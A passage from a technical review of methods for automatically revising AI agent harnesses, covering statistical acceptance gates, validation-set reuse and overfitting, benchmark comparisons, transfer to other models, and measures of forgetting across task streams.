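HarnessEvolve's two conditions could also take uncertainty into account. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes a gate with a similar structure:

$$\underline{L}(c') \ge \lambda \quad \text{and} \quad \overline{D}(c') \le \kappa$$

$L$ measures how much the candidate contributes on tasks the agent was failing, and $D$ measures how much it disturbs the tasks to be retained. The underline marks the lower end of the confidence interval for $L$, and the overline marks the upper end of the interval for $D$. The gain must therefore be large enough, and the harm small enough, even at these pessimistic ends. The rule also requires a positive lower bound on the overall gain.

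Such a gate needs far more data than HarnessEvolve collects. With one attempt at each of 40 equally hard tasks, the standard error of the difference is 8.9 points. An edit would have to gain about 15 points, or six tasks, for the 95% lower bound to exceed zero, so the gate would reject almost every edit with a real but modest benefit.

Stopping a test as soon as the result is clear saves attempts. But an ordinary significance test will accept too many useless edits if it is checked after every task and stopped at the first significant result. *PACE* (2026) therefore uses an anytime-valid test, which keeps the chance of a false acceptance below a chosen level $\alpha$ no matter when the test stops.

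The test works like a series of bets. In a simple version, the system starts with one unit of money and looks only at tasks where exactly one of the two harnesses succeeds. On each of these tasks, it bets half its money that the candidate succeeded. If the edit does nothing, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one unit into $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the system accepts the edit once it has 20 units. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. The system may reach 20 units quickly if the edit is useful, but it usually loses money if the edit is useless.

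In the *PACE* experiments, a greedy rule accepted any edit that raised the score, and 33% to 53% of the edits it accepted were false acceptances. The betting test made none, at $\alpha$ values from 0.01 to 0.10 and with 20 to 80 tasks, and it found the one real improvement every time. That improvement was very large, about 57 points. The experiments show that the test resists noise, but not that it can find a five-point gain with so few tasks.

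False acceptances can lower an agent's accuracy, as a second experiment showed with a small model whose answers varied from run to run. The greedy rule accepted about 15 edits per run, and the agent's accuracy on separate tasks drifted below its starting level. With the betting test, which accepted almost no edits, accuracy stayed at the starting level. However, a gate this strict slows the agent's learning if some of the edits it rejects are useful.

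### What testing costs

Testing an edit usually takes much more compute than writing it. HarnessEvolve tests a candidate on three batches, or 120 tasks. If it also reruns the current harness for a fair comparison, the total is 240 attempts. Only 40 of these, the current harness's attempts on the current batch, are needed for diagnosis anyway. Self-Harness uses 200 attempts for each harness it evaluates on SWE-bench Verified. In Luo and colleagues' system, a candidate that passes the first screen needs 462 attempts on BrowseComp+, a benchmark of search questions.

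Yang and colleagues report that a whole SkillOpt run, including the practice attempts, used between 21 and 214 million tokens. Each point gained on the test tasks took 0.6 million tokens for spreadsheets, but 46.4 million for questions about scanned documents. The developer uses these tokens only once, since the finished skill file needs no further optimisation.

Testing in stages saves attempts without changing the acceptance rule. HarnessEvolve could run the current batch first and try the earlier ones only if the candidate passes. In the calculation above, 44% of useless edits would fail at the first stage, and rejecting each one there would save up to 160 attempts.

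Luo and colleagues also tested a way of reusing old results. A revised harness usually behaves much like the one it came from, so the system can combine a few new attempts with the scores of earlier versions, giving less weight to more distant ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{s + \sum_i w_i s_i}{k + \sum_i w_i k_i}$$

For a given task, the new harness succeeded in $s$ of $k$ attempts, and earlier version $i$, which has weight $w_i$, succeeded in $s_i$ of $k_i$. Suppose the new harness succeeded in its only attempt and its parent succeeded in one of three. If the parent has a weight of 0.5, the estimate is $(1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6$.

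On BrowseComp+, this method reached the same decision as full testing for all seven revised harnesses, using 1,078 attempts instead of 3,231. It also matched all 14 decisions in a replay of stored results from two benchmarks. Both samples are small. The method also pulls every estimate towards the parent's score, so it may hide a sudden loss on a task that the parent always solved. Luo and colleagues limit the weight of old results for this reason. They used full testing for their main results.

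### When to stop revising

A system also needs a rule for when to stop looking for edits. HarnessEvolve ends a pass through the training tasks after the performance gate rejects ten edits in a row. It ends the run after five passes without a better validation score, or after twenty passes in total.

The limit of ten consecutive rejections is a poor test of whether the optimiser can still find useful edits. Even if every new edit had no effect, the gate would accept each one with a 24% chance, and any acceptance resets the count. On average, it would test about 63 useless edits before rejecting ten in a row, and would accept about 15 of them. The limit on passes without a better validation score is more useful, although that score is also noisy.

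Luo and colleagues stop after ten rounds in which no candidate beats the original harness, or after twenty rounds in total. But each new candidate builds on the best harness found so far, so once the system has found a real improvement, an edit that adds nothing will still usually beat the original. Counting the rounds since a candidate last beat its own parent by a set margin would be more informative. SkillOpt makes a fixed number of passes, four by default, which at least makes the cost easier to predict.

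### The missing test of the gate itself

Jiang and colleagues tested HarnessEvolve without several of its parts, but never without the performance gate, so we don't know how much of the system's accuracy depends on it. In their plots, the two gates together rejected a substantial share of candidates, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as effective filtering. But the calculation above suggests that the performance gate would reject 45% of edits with a true five-point gain, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that the gates rejected the right edits.

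Yang and colleagues list the gate among the parts of SkillOpt that matter most to their results, but they also don't test the system without it. Their experiments remove only the limit on the size of edits, the list of rejected edits and the slower updates between passes. *PACE* compares a gate with greedy acceptance, but the greedy rule is itself a lax gate, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without one.

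A proper test of HarnessEvolve's performance gate would accept every edit that passes the quality gate and leave the rest of the system unchanged, including the choice of the best snapshot at the end of each pass. That choice might make up for much of the damage from bad edits, in which case the performance gate would add little. A second version of the test could accept edits at random, at the same rate as the performance gate. If random acceptance did equally well, the benefit would come from changing the harness less often, and the 240 attempts per candidate would be better used for diagnosis.

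## Validating the final harness on unseen tasks

A revision run produces a series of saved harnesses, and the developer has to choose one and report how well it performs. After each pass through the training tasks, HarnessEvolve runs the saved snapshots on the validation tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. That score usually overstates how well the agent will do on new tasks, and the overstatement grows as the system reuses the same validation tasks to choose snapshots.

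### How a validation set wears out

Suppose a run of the SQL agent has produced 20 snapshots, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and each attempts 100 validation questions. If the scores are independent, each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$ questions. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

$$80 + 1.87 \times 4 \approx 87.5$$

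The developer therefore sees a harness that scored about 87.5% on validation but will solve only 80% of new questions. Choosing it does no harm if all 20 harnesses are equally good, but reporting 87.5% would overstate its performance. If some harnesses are better than others, the developer may also choose one that scored well by luck over a better one.

The effect is smaller when all the snapshots attempt the same tasks, for the same reason that paired comparisons made the performance gate less noisy. The third column of the table assumes that every snapshot always solves 70 of the 100 shared tasks, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time.

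| Snapshots compared | Best score, 100 independent tasks each | Best score, 100 shared tasks of mixed difficulty | Best score, 400 independent tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| 60 | 89.3% | 85.2% | 84.6% |

The same arithmetic affects progress charts. The best validation score in a growing pool of snapshots can't fall, and it would rise even if every new snapshot were only as good as the first. Jiang and colleagues plot this score for HarnessEvolve and take its gradual rise as a sign of strict quality control, which the rise alone can't establish. They also write that the final agent is no worse than the best snapshot in the pool, which holds for its measured validation score but not necessarily for its true accuracy.

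In a real run, the validation tasks can do more than pick a winner. If the next edit builds on the harness that won the last comparison, earlier validation results also influence which harnesses get written. A pair of upper limits shows why this matters. If a developer writes $k$ harnesses before looking at any results and then compares them on $n$ tasks, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy on average by at most

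$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

which is 12 points for 20 harnesses and 100 tasks. If the system instead makes $k$ accept-or-reject decisions in a row, and each decision affects the next edit, the run could end in any of $2^k$ harnesses. The limit becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2}{2n}}$$

or 26 points for 20 decisions. Real optimisers should stay well below this ceiling, because they write edits to fix failures and not to exploit the quirks of validation tasks they can't see. Still, hiding the validation questions from the optimiser doesn't keep the validation set fresh, because every decision reveals a little about it.

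### Reusing validation tasks more safely

Two methods from 2015 limit how much each use of a validation set reveals. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a filter that sits between the analyst and the validation set. Applied to harnesses, the filter would compare a candidate's training score with its validation score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the optimiser learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, which itself has random noise added, it returns the validation score with noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times.

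With a threshold of five points, the filter would report 84% for a SQL harness that scores 84% in training and 82% in validation. For a harness that had memorised answers and scored 95% and 81%, it would report about 81% and use one unit of the budget. The developer needs new validation tasks only when the budget runs out, so a system that seldom overfits can make many checks. Dwork and colleagues tried the method on data with random labels, where no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. Repeated use of an ordinary validation set produced classifiers with an apparent accuracy above 60%, while the filter kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

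Blum and Hardt (2015) designed *The Ladder* for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It publishes a new score only if the entry beats the best published score by more than a set step, and it rounds what it publishes, so competitors can't move up the leaderboard by collecting many tiny, lucky gains. If the step is four points and the published best is 80%, a harness that scores 83% changes nothing. One that scores 85% moves the published best to 84%, the nearest multiple of four, and a later score of 87% again changes nothing.

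Both methods work best with far more data than agent benchmarks offer. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 records in their experiment. With 100 independent tasks and a four-point step, at least one of 20 useless snapshots would still beat a published 80% about 94% of the time. A ten-point step would cut this to about 5%, but it would also filter out most real improvements. Similarly, noise large enough for the reusable holdout to protect 100 tasks would also hide a gain of a few points.

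HarnessEvolve, Self-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering use neither method and compare raw scores. HarnessEvolve's performance gate has a minimum-gain setting that could work like the Ladder's step, but Jiang and colleagues set it to zero. For agents, larger validation sets and a separate test set are probably more practical than either method. *TransHarness* (2026) cites four papers from the same year that separate the search for a harness from its final test.

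### Which tasks produced the headline scores

The three systems differ in how far they separate these uses of tasks:

| System | Tasks the optimiser learns from | Tasks that help choose the harness | Tasks behind the headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessEvolve | Training tasks | Training and validation tasks | Separate test tasks |
| Self-Harness | "Held-in" tasks | Held-in and "held-out" tasks | The same held-in and held-out tasks |
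| Agentic Harness Engineering | All 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks | The same 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks |

### HarnessEvolve on separate test tasks

HarnessEvolve has the soundest design of the three. Jiang and colleagues compared it with GEPA, SkillOpt and ACE, which revises written advice that the agent reads with each task. All methods used the same training, validation and test split. The first four rows of the table show results on questions about telecoms networks, and the last three show results on public benchmarks run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

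| Benchmark | Seed harness | Best rival | HarnessEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudCoreNetwork-QA, Qwen3.6-27B | 43.4% | 65.3% (GEPA) | 86.9% |
| CloudCoreNetwork-QA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.5% | 65.3% (SkillOpt) | 85.9% |
| Wireless-QA, Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 89.0% (SkillOpt) | 89.7% |
| Wireless-QA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.9% | 90.1% (ACE) | 92.8% |
| SearchQA | 86.5% | 90.0% (ACE) | 92.9% |
| OfficeQA | 62.8% | 68.9% (ACE) | 70.9% |
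| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 74.6% (SkillOpt) | 76.4% |

HarnessEvolve came first every time, but it led by more than three points only on CloudCoreNetwork-QA, an in-house dataset. Jiang and colleagues don't give the number of test tasks or report repeated runs, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller leads are real. Most of the OfficeQA scores would fit a test set of 172 questions, and on a set that size the two-point lead would be three or four questions. HarnessEvolve can also edit the whole harness, while each rival edits only one part, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from its diagnosis and gates.

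HarnessEvolve wrote the skills in the agent framework OpenClaw. Jiang and colleagues then moved them, without further revision, to four other frameworks. The table shows how much adding the skills changed each framework's accuracy on the test tasks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | OpenCode | DeepSeek Harness | LAMAgent | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | +30.4 | +30.4 | +35.0 | +1.1 |
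| OfficeQA | +4.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| SearchQA | +2.7 | +1.4 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve cases and was unchanged in the other. The gains of 30 points or more on SpreadsheetBench are good evidence that the skills' spreadsheet advice works outside OpenClaw. The gains on the other two benchmarks were small. The test keeps the benchmark fixed, so a rule that relies on a quirk of OfficeQA's documents could transfer to all four frameworks and still fail on other documents.

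Without the skills, all four frameworks scored between 74.4% and 79.1% on OfficeQA, above the 70.9% that OpenClaw reached after revision. Jiang and colleagues don't say which model they used in the transfer test, so a different model may explain part of the gap. If it was the same model, a developer working on OfficeQA would have gained more by changing frameworks than by running HarnessEvolve. A large gain over a weak seed harness doesn't show that the final harness is good, so a report should also compare it with a strong existing harness.

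### Self-Harness and its "held-out" tasks

In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues do not show the optimiser the held-out tasks, but they use them in every round to accept or reject edits. This report therefore classes them as validation tasks, and Self-Harness has no test set.

The largest held-out gain that Zhang and colleagues report on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is MiniMax M2.5's rise from 40.5% to 61.9%. They used 64 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, with two attempts at each. They don't state how they divided the 64, but a split of 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks reproduces every percentage they report for this benchmark. That split would mean that MiniMax M2.5 rose from 17 to 26 successes in 42 held-out attempts, and the other two models from 10 to 16 and from 18 to 24.

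Nine extra successes would be fairly strong evidence in a single comparison on fresh tasks, but they are weaker evidence here because the system had been selecting for high scores on the same 21 tasks. If ten candidates that improved nothing each made 42 independent attempts with a true success rate of 40%, the best would score about 52% on average. Luck could therefore account for a good part of the gains, although its effect would be smaller if some tasks were always easy or hard.

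Zhang and colleagues stress that all nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both sets of tasks. This is much less surprising given the acceptance rule, which blocks any edit that appears to lower either score. The size of the gains is more convincing. On AppWorld, whose held-out set has 90 tasks, GLM-5 rose from 41.1% to 77.8% (74 to 140 successes in 180 attempts). Selecting among ten useless candidates would add only about six points to that score. The final harness included instructions to read every page of a list before changing any records, and to distinguish requests for an action from requests for information. Both rules should help on many tasks of this kind.

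Most of GLM-5's gain on AppWorld is therefore probably real, but its gain of one success on SWE-bench Verified is almost no evidence of improvement. Running the nine seed and final harnesses on tasks the gate had not used would have given fair estimates for all of them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has few tasks to spare, but Zhang and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Agentic Harness Engineering on its own 89 tasks

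Lin and colleagues report that ten rounds of revision raised the success rate on these tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%, or from 124 to 137 successes in 178 attempts. The final figure is the score of the best version from a single run. Even if all ten versions had the same true success rate as the seed, the best would score about five points above that rate on average, assuming independent attempts at equally hard tasks, or perhaps three points above it with a more realistic mix of difficulty. The optimiser had also read trajectories from these tasks, so some of the remaining gain may be specific to them.

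The same problem affects the comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which scored 71.9% with the same underlying model. Lin and colleagues present the result as a win over a human-designed harness. But their harness was revised over ten rounds using the test tasks, and there is no sign that Codex was tuned on them.

Lin and colleagues checked whether the harness had overfitted by running it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 378 of the 500 tasks (75.6%), compared with 376 (75.2%) for the seed, a difference far too small to count as an improvement. It solved about four more tasks than the seed in the Django web framework and about two fewer in scikit-learn, a machine learning library.

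The revised harness used 12% fewer tokens, an average of 461,000 per attempt instead of 526,000, and the average fell in all seven repositories listed. Lin and colleagues suggest that tools and middleware save the model from working out the same steps again on every task. Two rival methods that had also been optimised on Terminal-Bench 2 used more tokens than the seed on SWE-bench Verified and solved slightly fewer tasks. The evidence thus supports the claim that the revised harness did equally well on new tasks with fewer tokens, but not that the 7.3-point gain in success carries over.

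A second check replaced GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting, which Lin and colleagues had used throughout the revision, with other models and settings:

| Model running the harness | Seed | Revised harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | +10.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | – | – | +2.3 |
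| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | – | – | +2.3 |

All five gains are positive, so the harness isn't merely fitted to one model's habits. But these runs reuse the original 89 tasks, so a memory note that helps GPT-5.4 with a particular task can help DeepSeek with it too. To show that the harness improves other models in general, Lin and colleagues would have to run them on tasks the optimiser had never seen.

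### Revising the harness or just trying again

Even on the original tasks, a gain means little if a simpler method would have achieved more with the same effort. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave Agentic Harness Engineering and several simple alternatives a budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in the earlier version. The table shows average success rates for three models, each based on two runs.

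| Method | No access to the grader's tests | Access to the grader's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Seed harness, five attempts, then pick one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revised harness, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Without the grader's tests, the optimiser could learn only from the agent's trajectories, and revision slightly lowered the average score. The agent did better by making five attempts and choosing the one it judged best. With the tests, revision gained 2.1 points, while repeated attempts gained 14.4.

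A deployed agent could not be expected to reach 82.0%, because the method used the hidden tests to find a successful attempt among the five. Repeated attempts also cost five times as much on every future task, whereas a developer pays for revising a harness once. Wang and colleagues ran a reduced version of Agentic Harness Engineering, with five rounds instead of ten, one attempt per task instead of two, and no initial search of public sources for useful skills, so a full run might produce larger gains. Even so, their results show that repeated attempts are a serious alternative to revising the harness, and the revised harnesses generalised only to a limited extent when they tested them on separate tasks.

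Revision did better in long games. With equal budgets, a harness revised for a single game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and by 11% on the games in the EdgeBench benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that these games suit revision because they are hard, differ from what the model has seen before, and give detailed feedback. The goal here is to play the same game better, so practising on it is legitimate. A developer who wants one harness for many games would still have to test it on new ones.

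### Transfer to other models and kinds of task

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares optimisers, blocks their access to the test tasks and limits each run to eight evaluations. They tested eight optimiser set-ups on five benchmarks, running each set-up three times. On most benchmarks, they chose the best version on validation tasks and scored it on test tasks. GAIA had 87 validation questions but no separate test set, so its results are less reliable.

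In a summary of the project, Ursekar and colleagues highlight a 1.9-fold improvement on TAU-Bench Retail, a simulation of customer service in a shop. The rise, from 38% to 72%, came from the best of 21 runs. No set-up averaged more than 55% over its three runs. Although each run kept its test set separate, choosing the best of 21 test scores raises the same problem as the 20 snapshots.

Ursekar and colleagues tested transfer by giving other models harnesses that optimisers had developed for GPT-4.1 mini. Success rose in 12 of the 22 comparisons, fell in nine and stayed level in one. The best TAU-Bench Retail harness raised success by 24 points with GPT-4.1 and 22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a GAIA harness that raised success by seven points with GPT-4.1 lowered it by six with Gemini Flash. A developer who changes the model should therefore retest the harness before relying on it.

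An edit that improves results on one kind of task can also worsen them on another. One run added an elaborate verification tool to a simple agent, which then answered five more of GAIA's 87 multi-step questions. But it answered eight fewer of 45 short factual questions from SimpleQA, because the tool made easy questions needlessly complicated. Testing on GAIA alone would have made the edit look like a success.

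*Evo-Bench* compares nine models as optimisers on a larger scale. Each model revises a single harness for search, office and general tasks, using 160 validation tasks whose results and trajectories it can read. This report counts these as training tasks too. The final harness is then run on 448 separate tasks, so its final score is a proper test of performance on unseen tasks.

All nine models improved on the seed harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, raising the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a combination of human-designed harnesses. Most of the progress was in search, where gains ranged from 12.5 to 34.8 points. The seed had only a command line and a way to submit answers, so an optimiser could raise scores a lot by adding tools to search the web and read pages. On office tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3.

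These gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. The benchmark's designers ran 12 trial harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and favoured tasks on which the better harnesses scored higher. This makes it easier to tell optimisers apart, but leaves out tasks on which the harness makes little difference. Four models wrote the trial harnesses, and three of them later took the top three places, so the choice of tasks may have favoured the kinds of harness those models write.

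*Evo-Bench* also describes its harnesses as transferable between models, but its test appears to repeat the whole revision for each new working model instead of moving a finished harness. This shows that the revision process works with several models. A developer who wants to reuse one harness needs the kind of test that Ursekar and colleagues ran. Even repeating the revision for each model didn't improve every score. When Qwen3.7-Max revised a harness for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

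Results were similarly mixed on HarnessDev, a benchmark that tests how well models create and improve harnesses. Gains from revision were unstable, carried over only partly to held-out tasks, and depended strongly on which model ran the harness.

### Early peaks

More rounds of revision don't always help. On the tool-using benchmarks in VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues usually found the best version in the first half of a run. On GPQA and MATH, which cover scientific and mathematical reasoning, test scores stayed flat as the optimiser's evaluation limit rose from two to 32.

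*Evo-Bench* also reports early saturation, and suggests that models find good structures quickly and then damage them with later edits. Claude Opus 4.8's best validation score so far averaged 51.4 over the run, but its final harness scored 45.8 on the separate tasks. Because the benchmark tests the last version rather than the best one, harmful late edits could explain the gap, but so could overfitting to the validation tasks or luck in the best validation score. Running both the best and the last version on the separate tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

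Stopping early can miss later improvements. *Evo-Bench* raised the budget from 10 rounds and 24 hours to 20 rounds and 48 hours, and the final scores of both models it tested went up. It ran each experiment only once, so the trend is uncertain. The safest course is to save every version, choose among them on validation tasks, and use the test tasks only after the choice is final.

### A protocol for a trustworthy report

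1. **Divide the tasks before the first run.** Keep training, validation and test tasks separate. If the SQL agent will have to work with new databases, put whole databases in the test set, since new questions about the racing database would test something easier.
2. **Record every use of the validation tasks.** State how many harnesses the system compared on them, and whether the optimiser saw only scores or also answers and trajectories. Bring in new validation tasks when a run has used the old ones many times.
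3. **Freeze one harness, then run the test.** Run the seed, the final harness and a strong existing harness on the same test tasks with the same model and time limits. Alternate between the three during the test.
4. **Include a simple use of the same budget.** Give the seed harness several attempts per task and let the agent choose one without seeing the grader's tests. Report the cost of revision separately from the cost of each later task.
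5. **Give counts and uncertainty.** Report the number of tasks and attempts, a confidence interval for the difference, and how many tasks the final harness gained and lost. Reliably detecting a five-point gain can take about 700 attempts per harness, as calculated earlier.
6. **Repeat the whole revision from the seed.** Three or more runs show how much the outcome depends on luck. Report their average as the main result, with the best run as an extra.
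7. **Test each claim of transfer on unseen tasks.** A claim about other models needs those models to run the frozen harness on new tasks, and a claim about other kinds of work needs a different benchmark.
8. **Retire the test set once it has influenced an edit.** If a developer reads the test failures and revises the harness again, those tasks have become training tasks, and the next report needs new ones.

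## Measuring what a changing harness forgets

A revised harness can do well on new test tasks but have lost an ability that an earlier version had. Testing on one fixed kind of task reveals little of this forgetting. If every practice question is about the racing database, each failure prompts edits to the same set of skills. An edit that damages one of those skills soon causes failures in practice, so the optimiser can repair the damage. There are also no unrelated lessons that could displace the old ones when space is limited.

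In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA revised one prompt in two phases, both with tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and it kept all three task-specific lessons from the first phase. This is only partly reassuring, because nothing in the second phase favored removing them.

Individual tasks can still break within a benchmark, as the unpredicted regressions in Agentic Harness Engineering showed. *SEAGym* (2026) checks for such losses by rerunning every saved snapshot on the same 80 training tasks, since a higher total can hide failures on tasks the agent used to solve. One snapshot from Agentic Harness Engineering did badly because an edit had broken the harness, which *SEAGym* does not count as ordinary forgetting. If many unrelated tasks fail at once, a developer should check the control code for a fault before concluding that the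 agent has lost a skill.

### Plasticity, interference and forgetting

To measure forgetting, Chen and colleagues train the agent on a stream of tasks divided into blocks, with each block drawn from a different group of tasks. They don't tell the agent when the group changes. At the end of each block, they freeze the harness and test it on held-out tasks from every group, including groups the agent hasn't seen yet.

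Let $A[t,k]$ be the accuracy on group $k$, in percent, after $t$ training tasks. The seed harness scores $B_k = A[0,k]$. The block for group $k$ begins after task $\sigma_k$ and ends with task $\tau_k$, and the whole stream ends at task $T$. Plasticity is what the agent has gained on a group by the end of that group's own block:

$$P_k = A[\tau_k,k] - B_k$$

Interference is how far accuracy falls below the seed before the group's block begins, averaged over the $M_k$ tests up to that point:

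$$I_k = \frac{1}{M_k} \sum_{0 < t \le \sigma_k} \max(0,\; B_k - A[t,k])$$

Forgetting is the fall from the end of the group's block to the end of the stream:

$$F_k = \max(0,\; A[\tau_k,k] - A[T,k])$$

Stability combines the two losses over all $K$ groups, with a minus sign so that zero is the best possible score:

$$S = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (I_k + F_k)$$

Suppose the SQL agent practises on the racing database, then on a programming forum's database, then on hospital records, with 50 questions each. These invented results show accuracy in percent, with the score at the end of each group's own block in bold:

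| Test questions | Seed | After racing | After forum | After hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 | **60** | 56 | 52 |
| Forum | 60 | 58 | **66** | 67 |
| Hospital | 40 | 37 | 39 | **48** |

Plasticity is 10 points for racing, 6 for the forum and 8 for the hospital, an average of 8. Before its block, the forum score was 2 points below the seed. The hospital score was 3 points below the seed and later 1 point below, an average of 2, so both domains have an interference of 2 points. Racing has no interference because it came first, but it then lost 8 points by the end of the stream. The forum score went up, which counts as zero forgetting. Stability is therefore $-(2 + 2 + 8)/3 = -4$.

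The final harness beats the seed by 2, 7 and 8 points, or 5.7 on average. A developer who looked only at the average would think the run had succeeded and miss that the agent had lost most of what it had learned about racing.

Interference and forgetting count losses and ignore gains, so random variation makes both look larger. Suppose a harness loses nothing, its true success rate is 60%, and each score comes from 400 attempts. If all tasks are equally hard, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Counting gains as zero then gives an average apparent loss of 1.4 points. If only a fifth of the tasks can succeed on one attempt and fail on another, the average apparent loss is about 0.6 points.

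*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) instead measures forgetting as the drop from the best score the agent has reached so far. If the racing score had risen to 62% during the forum block before falling to 52%, this definition would record a loss of 10 points rather than 8. But the best of several scores is often a lucky one, so this definition exaggerates forgetting more. The paper also reports backward transfer, the net effect of later updates on earlier tasks, so a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another.

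Averages can also hide rare but severe losses. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* therefore reports how often performance falls, how large the fall is when it happens, and the mean loss in the worst 10% of cases. It finds that forgetting is uncommon but sometimes severe, and that several methods with low forgetting had also learned little.

### Three methods on four streams

Chen and colleagues built their streams from three benchmarks. BIRD supplies the text-to-SQL questions, including those about motor racing. In BFCL, the agent carries out a user's requests by calling functions, for example to book travel or manage files. One group of BFCL tasks leaves out details the agent needs, so the agent should ask the user for them. The other supplies every detail, and the grader penalises unnecessary questions. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments.

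| Stream | Order of the blocks | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Racing database, forum database, medical database | The subject |
| Workflow | Incomplete requests, complete requests | Whether to ask before acting |
| Domain | Science experiments, complete requests, racing database | The whole environment |
| Compound | Forum database, racing database, incomplete requests, complete requests | All of these in turn |

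Each block has 50 training tasks. Each group has 50 separate test tasks, or 90 for ScienceWorld, and the agent attempts each one eight times every time it is tested. The agent uses Gemini 3.6 Flash throughout. Of the three methods, ReasoningBank adds memories, GEPA rewrites the main prompt, and Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, files and control code. The table gives averages over the four streams in percentage points, from a mean seed accuracy of 62.0%.

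| Method | Final gain | Mean gain over all tests | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and lost the most, but still finished with the highest accuracy. A developer who cares only about the final average would choose it, but one whose users depend on every earlier ability might not. Three of GEPA's twelve results for individual groups account for almost two thirds of its total loss. Revision brought almost no benefit on the topic stream, where ReasoningBank gained 0.3 points, GEPA lost 1.7 and Meta-Harness lost 1.5.

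Some of the measured instability is probably noise. By the calculation above, chance alone would give an average stability between about −0.8 and −1.8 on these streams. The figures for ReasoningBank and Meta-Harness are only slightly worse than this range, while GEPA's is far outside it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. Across the twelve combinations of method and stream, the correlation between the two is about −0.72, but part of it comes from how they are defined. The score at the end of a block enters both plasticity and forgetting, so a lucky score there raises both, and an agent that has learned nothing about a group has no gain to lose. The trade-off also has exceptions, such as the compound stream, where Meta-Harness learned less than GEPA and forgot more. Meta-Harness looked very stable on the topic and workflow streams because its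 validation gate rejected at least half of the proposed updates, and it was much less stable there without the gate.

### How rewriting a shared prompt loses lessons

The cause of GEPA's losses is easier to see in its prompts, because Chen and colleagues traced each line to the block where it first appeared. On the topic stream, rules from the racing block made up the whole strategy section at first, then 75% of it, then 40%. Racing accuracy fell from 7.5 points above the seed to 3.5 above, and then to 2.0 below.

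On the compound stream, GEPA moved from databases to function calls and condensed seven sections of SQL advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034. Before this, the agent scored 4 points above the seed on racing questions, but it had lost that gain by the end of the stream.

Compression doesn't always destroy a lesson, though. Rules from the forum block shrank from 41% of the same prompt to 15%, but accuracy on forum questions fell only from 7 points above the seed to 6. A developer can use a shrinking section to decide which ability to test, but needs the test result to know whether the agent has lost that ability.

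GEPA sometimes keeps all the old sections of a prompt. On the domain stream, it left all six sections on science experiments word for word and added new ones below, so the prompt grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters. The agent forgot nothing about the experiments. GEPA wasn't instructed to preserve old sections in either case, so a developer can't rely on it to do so.

A shared prompt can also lower accuracy on a group of tasks before that group appears in training. After the two database blocks of the compound stream, the prompts from GEPA and Meta-Harness instructed the agent to explore the data and test its commands before submitting an answer. This is good advice for SQL, but on incomplete requests, which had not yet appeared in training, it encouraged the agent to look for the missing detail with its tools when it should have asked the user. Accuracy on those requests fell 6.8 points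 below the seed with GEPA and 4.8 points below it with Meta-Harness.

The largest loss came when two groups of requests looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. The seed agent asked for missing details in about 5% of the incomplete requests. After GEPA ran on a block of these requests, the agent asked in 29.8%, and accuracy was 15.5 points above the seed. The next block contained only complete requests, where asking is a mistake, and GEPA rewrote its advice to favour immediate action. When the agent faced incomplete requests again, it asked in 11.2% of runs, and accuracy fell by 13 points.

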